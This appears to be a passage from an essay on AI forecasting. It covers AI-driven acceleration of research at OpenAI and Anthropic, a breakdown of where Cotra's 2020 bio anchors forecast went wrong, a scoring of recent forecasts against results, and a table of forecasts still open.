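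In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the typical respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff for three months to keep the best AI agents. Yet OpenAI's models seem to be improving only a little faster than the industry's. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 a year in Epoch AI's figures since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17 per cent faster, but the comparison is rough because the periods and indexes differ.

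Two companies with broadly similar tools report very different gains, one a near doubling and the other perhaps a sixth. Some of the difference must come from measurement, since each company uses its own index to score itself and only Anthropic let outsiders examine the data in this depth. Some of it may be real, because a company can automate most of its programming and still gain little if it doesn't have enough chips for experiments.

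The best reply to this objection is that other technologies have fed their own improvement without causing explosive economic growth, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said of steam engines and computers. This is a reason to look for better comparisons, not to give up on comparison. But the reply is weaker than it was in 2023. Even forecasters who took the feedback seriously expected less of it than has occurred. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected much.

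How the companies describe the change also matters to outside forecasters. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR also found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's assessment, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The American government made a similar choice when it left implosion out of the Smyth Report.

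### Cotra's forecast from biology

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s used biological quantities rather than past projects. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody would be able to afford enough compute to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the compute requirement on quantities such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, which she put at some 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. She then projected how quickly the available compute would grow, and her middle estimate fell in the early 2050s.

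Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the strange parts of Cotra's forecast held up. AI improved mainly through compute, and the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices were close to what she expected. Dropping the odder biological estimates and keeping only those based on the human brain barely changes her result. But Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it has grown 10.7-fold a year.

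If the requirement is *X* times what is available today and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the wait is

$$\frac{\log X}{\log g}$$

years. The review speaks of a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude in 2020, an *X* of 10<sup>12</sup>. At 3.6-fold growth that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12, which would move the date from 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's own dates were later than 2042 because in her model spending could not keep growing at the same pace.)

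The threefold error in yearly growth can be traced. Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study of image-recognition networks. By 2019 the best network needed about 44 times less compute to match the winner of the 2012 contest, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. She thought progress towards a transformative system would be slower, because researchers couldn't aim at it directly, and lowered the figure to about 1.3. Epoch AI estimates that the true rate is 3.0.

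| Part of the forecast | Yearly growth assumed | Yearly growth on better evidence | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | about a quarter |
| Caution about the study of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold (the study's own figure) | about a quarter |
| The study as a guide to the best AI systems | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold | about a half |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three errors, which were all in the same direction, multiply. About half of the mistake was a reference class problem. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on tasks where researchers have already found the easy gains, and the image test was of the second kind. Cotra had said that algorithms were the part she had studied least. The compute error arose mostly because she left out the growing length of training runs.

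The error was easy to correct once the data existed. In 2023 Davidson published a model like Cotra's that also allowed for AI speeding up its own research, and it gave a date of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Cotra's critics mostly objected to the wrong part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, and thought the riskiest one was Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing. He mentioned algorithms only in passing. Yudkowsky distrusted the biological quantities and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has appeared, but he was right that the date would come out earlier than the 2050s. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research came closest to the right objection. He expected faster progress in algorithms, and objected that Cotra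 had used single values for quantities that needed a range. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* describes a subtler fault, found by David Schneider-Joseph. To estimate how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that AI was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. But the same comparisons would give nearly the same answer for 2000 or 2040, even though the algorithms of those years were or will be entirely different. Comparisons between engineering and nature, like Kokotajlo's with birds, can show that a cruder design may work, but not how crude the present design is.

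One reader of the review suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If her figure for algorithms had been right, he suggested, she might have adjusted something else to avoid an embarrassing date. The review's author replied that Cotra had used the only study then available, and that even rounding its figure up would have given a date much too late. The reader pointed out that in 2022 she moved her estimate to about 2040 through several other changes to the model, so she had room to adjust. Nobody can settle this from outside, but the possibility is a good reason for forecasters to choose their methods before they see the date.

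### Eighteen months of forecasts against the results

Cotra was forecasting decades ahead, but some shorter-range forecasts can now be checked too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what forecasters expected from early 2025 onwards with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records on political and economic questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

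| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models finish 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
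| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem of the first rank | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last of these was the worst miss, by nearly 28 years. Todd did little better, giving a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and original discoveries. Mathematicians had taken decades or centuries to make such discoveries, which seemed to support his view, but this showed how long people take, not AI.

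He traced most of his other errors to caution. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. He had also taken low early test scores to mean that most of the work remained, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. He had corrected both habits by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

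The misses are less independent than they look in the table. Most depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so a forecaster who got that wrong was likely to get the others wrong too. Todd also scored himself, mostly on capabilities that a computer can test. Forecasters did well on questions about the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

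Even bold forecasts have been too low in some respects. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's group, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd reports, however, that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

None of the forecasts in the table relied on a comparison with the atomic bomb. People who compare AI to the Manhattan Project have seldom predicted what AI would be able to do by a given date, so their claims usually can't be scored this way.

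### Forecasts still open

The inputs to Cotra's forecast have proved wrong, but the 2050s are still too far off to tell whether her date is wrong too. The same is true of several other forecasts that people discuss as if events had already settled them.

| Forecast | Due | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: $225 billion a year in revenue for the leading AI companies | End of 2026 | Company accounts; Todd suspects he was too high |
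| AI Futures Project: AI surpasses human AI researchers | 2027 | Evidence that is mostly inside the companies |
| Aschenbrenner: the US government runs an AGI project in some form | 2027 or 2028 | Public record |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI's own measurements, unless outsiders are let in |
| Crox's figures in Davidson's model: AGI | 2030 | An agreed definition |
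| Davidson's base rates: 8% chance of AGI | 2036 | No single result |
| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI | Early 2050s | Growth or upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution |

If AGI arrived in 2030, that alone would not make Davidson's 8 per cent forecast a mistake, because he made it from the viewpoint of an imaginary recluse who knew nothing of AI's progress. It would show how much relevant information the recluse lacked.
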